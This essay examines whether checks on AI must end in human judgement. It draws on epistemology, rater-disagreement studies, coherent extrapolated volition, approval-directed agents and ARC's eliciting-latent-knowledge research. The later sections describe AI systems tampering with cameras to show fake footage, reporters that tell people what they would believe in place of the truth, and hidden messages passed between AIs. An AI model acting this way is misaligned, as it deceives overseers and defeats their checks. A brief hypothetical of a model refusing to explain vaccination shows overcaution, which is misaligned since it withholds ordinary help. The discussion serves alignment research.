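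A more promising method is to have people examine the disputed cases much more closely. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, on questions with answer labels. On one set of 350, GPT-6 led by 14.6 percentage points, but some of the labels might have been wrong. People therefore re-examined, without seeing the labels, every item that either judge seemed to have got wrong. They could use calculators, reference works and code, but not AI assistants. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and JEV on one, which widened GPT-6's lead to 16 points.

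The same approach could show that an AI judge is better than ordinary reviewers, if careful people with more time mostly sided with the AI when it and the reviewers disagreed. Researchers can also test a judge on questions whose answers they can get in another way, such as whether a program runs. In both cases, people would have good human reasons to trust a machine over most humans. This is consistent with the regress argument, which doesn't imply that a person should have the final say in each case.

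A check can rest on only a small amount of human judgement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people supplied the reference scores for 15 of the 54 directories in one benchmark. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, then used it to score the other 39. They admit that they argue against this arrangement in the rest of the paper, but explain that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

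### Moral realism and the two conclusions

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts and that people can be wrong about them. If they are right, the strong reading is false, because an AI's constitution could be unjust even if everyone who read it approved, much as a sum can be wrong even if everyone who checks it gets the same answer. Chisholm similarly holds that, in matters of belief, one state of mind can be objectively preferable to another, and a person who prefers the worse one is mistaken.

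Realism does little to undermine the weak reading, because realists also need a way to find out what the moral facts are, and they mostly rely on the same careful judgements as everyone else. An AI system could one day notice moral facts that people have missed, but people would need a reason to believe the system over themselves. Presumably they would look at how it handled cases they could already judge, or at whether its arguments changed their minds.

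The premises do not all support the same reading. Calling a flaw a departure from a standard gives some support to the strong reading if the standard is what somebody wanted, since wants belong to people. But wanting and judging are different, as Wu's participants showed when they defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier. The claim that written standards can be wrong fits the weak reading better, because a standard has to be wrong about something. The claim about how people discover mistakes does not settle what makes a standard right. To reach the strong conclusion, someone would have to add that what people want is whatever they would endorse under ideal conditions, and argue for that separately.

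Even the weak conclusion can mislead, because "ends" suggests that the last judgement is secure. A person's verdict can be as wrong as any benchmark, and another person can check it. In practice, people stop checking when they have no more doubts or no money to continue.

### The problem of the criterion

The difficulty is much older than AI. Chisholm calls it the problem of the criterion and compares it to being stuck on a wheel. People need a good procedure to tell true appearances from false ones, but they can't know that the procedure is good unless they already know which appearances are true.

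Descartes compared beliefs to a pile of apples that someone wants to sort before the rotten ones spoil the rest. Chisholm points out that sorting apples is easy because people already know what a bad apple looks and tastes like, whereas with beliefs the problem is finding the method of sorting. He divides this problem into two questions: what do people know, and how can they decide whether they know it? A sceptic thinks neither question can be answered, because each needs an answer to the other first. A "methodist", in Chisholm's sense, starts with a general criterion and applies it to particular beliefs, while a "particularist" starts with particular things that people plainly know and works out criteria from those.

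Chisholm sides with the particularists. A methodist's criterion covers an enormous range of cases, but the methodist can give no reason for choosing it over another. It may also rule out good beliefs along with bad ones. David Hume's criterion, that knowledge of the world must come from sensations, implies that nobody can know there are trees or houses. G. E. Moore would hold up a hand, say that he knew perfectly well it was a hand, and reject any theory that implied otherwise.

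Developers face the same choice when they write standards for AI. A developer who judged every answer by a fixed constitution would be a methodist of sorts. But suppose the constitution said to avoid all harm, and the model refused to explain vaccination because needles hurt. Nearly everyone would conclude that the rule was badly written, which is a particularist's response.

Particularists can still correct their own judgements. Chisholm starts from many ordinary cases of seeing things accurately and takes from them St Augustine's principle that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them, unless the occasion gives grounds for suspicion. Someone who accepts this principle and remembers being drugged an hour ago should doubt what they now see. So a criterion that rests on particular judgements can give people a reason to reject some of those judgements.

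This doesn't defeat the sceptic, who never granted that anyone knew the particular cases. Particularists also have little to offer someone whose "plain" cases differ from theirs. Chisholm says many reputable philosophers would disagree with him, and he finds every solution unappealing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes other responses, including the view that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, and also finds drawbacks in each.

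### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a method of correcting rules and particular judgements against each other. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955, though not under that name, according to the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*. People justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people accept. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular". He answered that the circle does no harm, because people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend.

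John Rawls later applied the method to ethics. As Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people start from considered judgements, which they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that would account for these judgements, compare rival principles and the arguments for them, and revise judgements or principles until the two agree. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, they also draw on theories from outside ethics, such as psychology, and any judgement can be revised, including the firmest convictions, which Rawls called "provisional fixed points".

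The stocking experiment shows how this could work for the people who rate AI answers. If someone showed the shoppers how strongly they had favoured the rightmost pair, they would presumably agree that a pair's position does not affect its quality. That principle rests on their own judgement, but it gives them a good reason to disregard their choices.

The charge of circularity is serious when a judgement is used to support a rule and the rule is then used to support that same judgement. Suppose a team dislikes a chatbot's reply because it is preachy, writes a rule against preachiness, and then cites the rule as evidence that the reply was bad. The rule adds no evidence beyond the original dislike. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed an independence constraint to exclude such cases, which requires the background theories that support a principle to rest partly on different judgements from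 the principle itself. If studies found that people stop asking for help from someone who lectures them, the rule would have support independent of the team's reaction to that one reply. Knight reports an objection that the constraint is superfluous, because anyone who tailored their background beliefs to fit wouldn't be following the method anyway. But people can do this by accident, so the constraint still seems useful.

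Richard Brandt objected that beliefs can fit together and still be fiction, so avoiding circularity isn't enough. Holding a moral belief firmly is no reason to think it credible. In an extreme case, someone unshakeably convinced that random killing is a duty could adjust all their other beliefs to fit. Defenders reply that the justification comes mainly from the process. A view that has survived comparison with rival principles and arguments is better supported than an unexamined one, even if it may still be false. Knight compares the convinced killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure doesn't help.

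The defence is reasonable, but it depends on people revising their judgements when they should. Knight cites an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral questions swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Philosophers who know about the effect can try to compensate for it, but they had to learn of it from an experiment because their own reflection hadn't revealed it.

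The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an older entry that Knight's replaced, presents the method as an account of justification rather than of truth. That fits the weak reading of the regress argument. Some realists use the method to gather evidence about moral facts, while Rawls thought it could proceed without assuming that there are any. People who follow it carefully may also settle on different standards. T. M. Scanlon advises tracing where their reasoning diverged and asking whose revisions were better. Sometimes neither side will have made a mistake, and he accepts that both views may then be equally justified.

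## Whose judgement counts, and under what conditions

Even if checks on AI end in human judgement, it still matters who is judging and in what state. A reviewer who skims an answer at the end of a long day may approve something they would reject the next morning. A second reviewer might reject it for reasons the first doesn't share.

### The source of human values

The post *Human AI complementarity* calls people "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human values. A commenter named Charlie objected that people answer differently in different contexts, so their answers can't all be direct reports of an underlying truth. Some people will even give a verdict and then, when asked about it, say they would rather trust another process, perhaps an AI. If people were always accurate, both the verdict and the later statement would have to be right.

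Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who wrote the post, replied that people have to hold a value for it to count as a human value. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, they argued, the action is not in line with human values. They had not meant that any particular group of people reports its values well, since time pressure, poor incentives or lack of expertise can make people's answers inaccurate. They admitted that "accuracy" was a misleading word for what they meant, and that it would be better to call people the source of information about human values. The commenter agreed with that.

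This shared claim is fairly weak, because among eight billion people somebody will endorse almost any action. It is also about human values, not about what is right, so a moral realist can accept it.

The two sides still disagree about what to do when human judgement is unreliable. Bridgers and colleagues want to improve the conditions in which people judge. For example, carefully chosen people could deliberate over a series of questions. An AI could then turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how it would apply in various scenarios. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could push back if their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

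The commenter thinks this plan will fail because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone framed the arguments. It is hard to say which of those conclusions is accurate. Some people may also regard snap judgements as an important part of being human, and not want anyone to correct for them. The commenter would prefer an AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict and act on the prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. The commenter adds that a real committee is easier for an AI to manipulate.

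Bridgers and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They would count the AI as successful if people endorsed its behaviour after careful thought and kept checking it, since values change and an AI might behave differently once in use. The commenter would be satisfied if the AI had learned the right notion of human values, whether or not anyone met to confirm it. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Bridgers and colleagues accept that people could do less once an evaluation had shown the AI to be accurate.

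Bridgers and colleagues seem right that somebody has to test the predictions, but testing them does not answer the commenter's worry about framing. Suppose 70% of a committee would approve a proposal if they heard its benefits first, and 40% if they heard its risks first. A perfect predictor would predict both figures correctly, but someone would still have to decide which order counts.

### Actual, informed and idealised judgement

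A person's actual judgement is the verdict they give, whatever the conditions. Their informed judgement is the verdict they would give if they knew the relevant facts. Their idealised judgement is the verdict they would give after larger improvements, such as thinking much faster or becoming the kind of person they would like to be.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's actual judgement favours A, while his informed judgement favours B. Few people would say that giving him the empty box helps him.

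In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the explanation that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With the boxes, Fred lacked a fact about the world. Here he doesn't, so Yudkowsky appeals instead to a Fred with less hatred, who would be horrified by the plan.

Even informed judgement can be hard to use as a standard. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. It asks whether an AI should help this person to smoke, and leaves the question open. The obvious first step is to tell the smoker the facts, after which their actual and informed judgements may coincide. But the smoker may not believe the AI, which then has to choose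 which of the two judgements to follow.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should at first be guided by humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, adds that the AI should act only to the extent that most existing people, improved in this way, would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly all of them might object to being turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

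The proposal includes measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain both at getting a banana and at not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky wanted distance and spread to weaken a request to do something more than they weaken a warning against doing it. If people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

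Yudkowsky preferred extrapolating people's wishes to writing a list of moral principles, because the people who wrote the list could be wrong, as most people once were about slavery. He accepted that programmers would still have to choose the starting point for the extrapolation, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, each right by its own standards. The programmers would also have to decide whose wishes to include. He would begin with the people now alive, and include chimpanzees only if the majority of those people's extrapolated wishes favoured it.

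Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would see the outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it, since even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge's actual judgement can overrule everyone's idealised judgement, it may block real moral progress, but without a judge nobody would catch an error in extrapolating that idealised judgement. Yudkowsky leaves the matter undecided.

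### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more modest use of improved judgement. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer does not need to be immensely wise, because they rate actions rather than entire futures. Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder, since an apathetic overseer would produce a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

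The disadvantage is that the agent does only what looks good to both it and the overseer. An approval-directed Go program would not have played AlphaGo's move 37 if its overseer had still thought the move was a blunder after long study.

The result also depends on how the overseer gives ratings. Suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, or take a detour. The overseer wants the agent to arrive safely, and the agent believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 compared with 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

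Christiano idealises human judgement only slightly. He suggests something closer to a few hours of thought at a desk, because a person who thought about a question for an extremely long time might change their priorities or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. The result is easier to predict and test than coherent extrapolated volition, but a few hours may not be enough to recognise a bad plan. An agent that searched through enough plans might find one whose description misled the overseer. Christiano proposes using AI help to keep the overseer smarter than whatever is generating the plans.

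### Telling values from mistakes

These proposals all need a way to distinguish what a person values from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. If a reviewer skims an AI's answer, misses a fault and approves it, they may have made a mistake, or they may have valued speed more than accuracy.

Suppose three reviewers skim the same faulty answer and approve it, each for a different reason. One answer in ten is faulty, only a full reading reveals the fault, and a full reading takes five minutes longer than skimming. If a reviewer would give up v minutes to stop one faulty answer, reading in full is worth v/10 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if v is more than 50. The first reviewer's v is 30, so skimming is the right choice. The other two have a v of 200 and should have read the answer in full, but one panicked about a deadline and the other thought that only one answer in 50 was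 faulty, which would make the reading worth just four minutes.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states this ambiguity as a theorem. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's behaviour in every situation is a policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and tries to work out p and R. But for any π and any R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is that a planner can ignore R and always produce π. So the reviewer's behaviour is compatible with wanting accuracy, wanting speed, or wanting faulty answers to get through.

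Watching the reviewer for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the reviewer would do in every situation. A reviewer who reads everything when there is no deadline might value accuracy and panic under pressure, or might care more about speed when time is short. If the reviewer later regrets the approval, an observer can treat the approval as a mistake only by assuming that regret shows what people want. That assumption is often reasonable, but Wu's participants sincerely defended answers they had rejected, so people's later comments aren't always a good guide.

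When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually use Occam's razor and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They show that some absurd explanations are hardly longer than a bare description of the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and acts that way regardless. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do, and so never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. If a reviewer wanted accuracy and an AI adopted the reversed explanation, the AI would try to help faulty answers get through.

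The claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. If people really do act by combining wants with a way of planning, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain their true wants and way of planning. The absurd explanations must reproduce the same behaviour, so they would contain the same material and be slightly longer. For example, an explanation that reverses both the wants and the planning would need a couple of extra minus signs. Physical laws have similar perverse rivals, and physicists still rely on simplicity.

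A sensible explanation of human behaviour has to say which behaviour is biased. It must distinguish paying more for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant high number, which is a bias, from paying more because the chocolate tastes better. Despite centuries of interest in human rationality, nobody has found a short rule for making such distinctions from behaviour. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a sensible explanation can't be simple, so it remains open whether a perfect search for the simplest explanation would find people's values. Either way, the theorem that behaviour alone doesn't determine those values still holds.

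In practice, researchers assume a model of how wants lead to behaviour instead of searching through every possible program. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this model will always be partly wrong. The important question is how far its errors distort the values that an AI infers. They cite an earlier study in which inaccurate models led to large errors, but better models reduced them. This suggests that developers could make progress without a complete theory of human bias.

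Background knowledge also helps. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf. An AI that already knows Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably thought the tin was tuna. Similarly, an AI that knew the reviewer had once resigned over careless checking could guess that the approval was a mistake. The AI would also have needed assumptions to interpret the resignation, but those might be less controversial.

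Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and experiments on gambling problems in which participants disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that learned people's normative assumptions would still have to deal with such disagreements.

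### Disagreement among raters

Raters who disagree about an AI's answer may have different values, or one of them may have misread it. Developers often combine raters' labels by averaging them or taking a majority vote. This is sensible if the differences are random mistakes, but it can hide a dispute about what a good answer is.

Raters sometimes disagree only about how to use the scale. If one person scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the answers identically but never give an answer the same score. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight AI systems, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their agreement was 0.014 on a measure that penalises such differences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlations between raters, which ignore how generous each one is, were still only 0.17 or 0.18. The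 raters also differed over which systems were better, so adjusting for generosity would not have removed the disagreement.

How often people agree also depends on what they are asked. *PairPref* (2026) asked two people about 400 situations in which an AI might use what it remembered about a user's preferences. They agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference was relevant, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies only 62% of the time. Part of this gap arises because matching a whole set is a stricter test. If two people agreed on 89% of individual replies and their disagreements were independent, they would match on a full set of four only about 63% of the time.

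Errors in human ratings don't seem to come mostly from a few bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how much each person's ratings varied on similar items with how much random ratings would vary. Most people were more consistent than random, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no distinct group of bad raters to remove. Haste isn't a reliable sign of a bad rating either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them, and did not find more disagreement when people read less of an answer. Agreement was higher when people re-read and lower when they took long, looping paths through the text, perhaps because those answers were harder to judge.

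A person's judgement can also change over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a rater scored some images again after six months, and the two sets of scores agreed only moderately (0.54). After examining the images whose scores had changed, the researchers concluded that the rater had become better at spotting errors in how the images represented people. If so, the later scores are closer to the rater's informed judgement, and averaging them with the earlier ones would make the record of that judgement less accurate.

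The strongest evidence of a real difference in values comes from psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that these differences came from each psychiatrist's coherent clinical philosophy. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average rating steadier, but it would still combine conflicting views about how to treat patients.

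By contrast, raters in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) agreed substantially about how AI models should respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters were not specialists, but they used criteria that clinicians had helped to write. They may have agreed because the criteria had already settled the questions on which specialists would differ.

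When raters disagree, a reasonable test is to show them whatever they missed and ask again. If they converge, the disagreement was probably a mistake, and if they still differ after seeing the same facts and arguments, it is more likely to be about values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach by collecting explicit criteria alongside people's choices on contested questions, so that others can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer.

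Such tests need data that many developers don't keep. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowd workers and two experts, and found large differences between the groups on individual items. Two other well-known datasets could not be used, because in one no two people had rated the same item, and the other gave only combined scores.

Even with good data, somebody has to decide what to do about real disagreements. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behaved on value-sensitive questions. Where the group disagreed with the company's written rules for its models, OpenAI decided which changes to make. It accepted some and rejected others, partly on practical grounds.

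### Evolutionary debunking

Longer reflection may not settle such disputes, because the values people keep after reflecting could still have an unreliable source. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once took a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill. It shaped human values by favouring those that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, which is no reason to expect those values to be correct.

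Some of these arguments are against particular values, such as self-interest, retribution, or favouring humans over other animals, and others are against all moral values at once. Reaching reflective equilibrium may not help against the second kind, because people would be testing each value against others with the same origin.

Dale and Saad argue that it doesn't help much to say that moral facts depend on human attitudes. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people would settle on with full information. That information includes the evolutionary history of their values, and some people might abandon a belief, such as that wasting food is always wrong, after learning where it came from. An AI that aimed at people's informed or idealised judgement would therefore have to work out how they would respond to debunking arguments.

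Debunking arguments are controversial, and some philosophers object that they would undermine too many other beliefs as well. Dale and Saad consider those that target all moral values the least plausible, since it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what one believes. But a powerful AI that began with acceptable values could still abandon them because of an unsound argument.

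For this reason, Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In one proposed test, the members would see fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person, who unknown to them is imaginary, in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would block the proposal. This protects against an argument that misleads only some members. However, members built from the same model may share more weaknesses than their different outlooks suggest, so one argument might mislead them all.

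## Testing alignment proposals by searching for counterexamples

Dale and Saad's parliament of AI systems is an alignment proposal, which combines a method with an argument that it would work. Nobody can yet test it on AI as powerful as the kind that worries Dale and Saad, but people can look for a counterexample, a specific case, real or imagined, in which the proposal would fail. For example, a single bad argument might mislead the whole parliament. Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, based a research method on this kind of criticism.

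### Christiano's method

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes an algorithm for training AI, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the algorithm leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he repairs the algorithm or replaces it. If he can't, he fills in more of the algorithm's details, which makes failures easier to spot, and keeps looking. He also rejects algorithms that are uncompetitive, because developers would probably choose a cheaper but more dangerous method.

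Suppose an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI then carries out the plan whose video they would rate highest. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows people fake footage that looks better than any real future could. Christiano wasn't certain this would ever happen, but nothing in the story contradicted what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to keep looking for a better algorithm.

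Sometimes the counterexample turns out to be wrong. One of Christiano's later ideas depended on finding a model of the world that people could understand. He imagined a counterexample in which an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. He then noticed that this was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A weaker version of the counterexample still worked, because an AI could think in terms unfamiliar to people without simulating every atom.

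Christiano focuses on the worst case because most methods for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks happen to learn, which may change as the networks get larger. He wants a method that works whatever they learn. This is a much stricter requirement, but he thinks it makes the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it usually behaves. Researchers can also use very simple imaginary cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too.

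In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story at 25–50%. If the attempt failed, he expected it to reveal simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which would be useful in itself. If it succeeded, he expected at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the strategy, not a proof of safety.

The method depends on judging which stories are plausible, and Christiano admits that this notion is very imprecise. Theoretical computer scientists also look for worst cases, such as a graph (a network of points and lines) on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can specify a graph completely by listing its points and lines, but nobody can list everything that happens in a story about the world. Christiano thinks that in practice the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists tend to describe such a graph loosely, perhaps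 as two dense clusters with a couple of lines between them, and fill in the details only if needed.

Christiano also compares alignment with the early days of modern cryptography. Cryptographers began with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. One of these, semantic security, requires roughly that an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing from an encrypted message, apart from its length, that they couldn't have worked out without it. He suspects that a similarly precise problem lies behind the vague talk of egregious misalignment, but he can't yet state it.

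### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known product of this method is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows about things that people can't see for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault.

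An AI operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for the owner to follow. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Some plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and make the camera still show a diamond, and the two kinds of plan may produce identical videos.

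The predictor's internal calculations must reflect the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If its answers were truthful, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

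The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that people can judge. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering was obvious, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers as people. They would hope that it went on to answer honestly in harder cases. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A direct translator reports what happened. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault or in the thief's bag.
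- A human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

Suppose people label 1,000 easy cases and get them all right. The human simulator and the direct translator both match every label, so the labels don't favour either. Adding harder cases makes things worse if people label those too. If tampering fools people in 20 of another 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, including the mistakes, while the direct translator matches only 980. Training on human answers therefore can't favour the direct translator in the cases that matter, where people are fooled.

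Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes how it could fail. The builder might ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label the results. The operator knows what really happened, so a reporter that copied the onlookers would get some answers wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough onlooker, who checks for, say, all 100 software weaknesses a person could think of instead of the few that would come to mind. That reporter would do well in training but miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

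The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, may find useful knowledge with far less compute than it takes to explain it. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor had learned might need much more compute to train than the predictor itself, which would make them uncompetitive. Assistants trained with less compute would leave gaps in people's knowledge, and the reporter could simulate people with those gaps.

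Finally, the builder could search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions. But that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people couldn't use it to tell where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They conclude that better data is not enough, and that the training process must favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. One idea is to reward simplicity, but this fails if the predictor's concepts are so alien that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person.

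The breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Cases in which people might disagree about whether the AI had made a mistake don't count.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to act as builders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A strategy could win without solving the problem, as long as it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample.

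The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes.

One winner, Sam Marks, imagined a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody watching can notice. This attempt differs very little from the ninth, so a direct translator would answer in nearly the same way. A human simulator would report nine times that the diamond was gone and then report that it was safe. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. ARC's counterexample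 was a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes such a state very slightly but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change a lot.

ARC often had to decide whether a counterexample was really new. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI. A reporter could cheat by hiding messages for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC considered this almost always possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed this way. Other proposals blocked such simple tricks but could still fail if the reporter hid messages in claims that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave those proposals prizes.

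For another family of proposals, ARC found a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one, and it wasn't sure whether that should disqualify them. It acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also said it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes and didn't have time to correct them. So although the contest tested proposals by argument, the reference standard was still the judgement of a small group of researchers.

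### ELK since the prize

Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to either solving ELK or clearly explaining why it is hard. Four years later there is no general solution, and researchers at Anthropic still list ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

There has been more progress on the explanation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the story of the human simulator as a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, an AI can get the best possible marks only by reproducing them, so every AI that gets those marks is dishonest. If the engineer makes no mistakes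 during training but would miss subtler faults later, an AI that predicts the engineer's opinion gets the same marks in training as an honest one. A training method that does not distinguish between AIs that perform equally well may produce either.

"Impossibility" slightly overstates the result. Friedl and colleagues proved that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but they didn't establish how likely honesty is. Their theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine how an AI reaches its answers, an approach ARC had already suggested. However, the proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without an ontology mismatch.

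The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved on to other approaches. One, described in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to tell whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the normal reason, that the diamond is there, or for an abnormal one, such as tampering. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, reports that nobody has turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and describes the work as "mostly on the back burner".

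The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. If a model behaves catastrophically once in a billion uses, a few thousand test runs will almost certainly miss it. ARC hopes to estimate such rates from the model's internal structure instead. Christiano, who returned as executive director in August 2026, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

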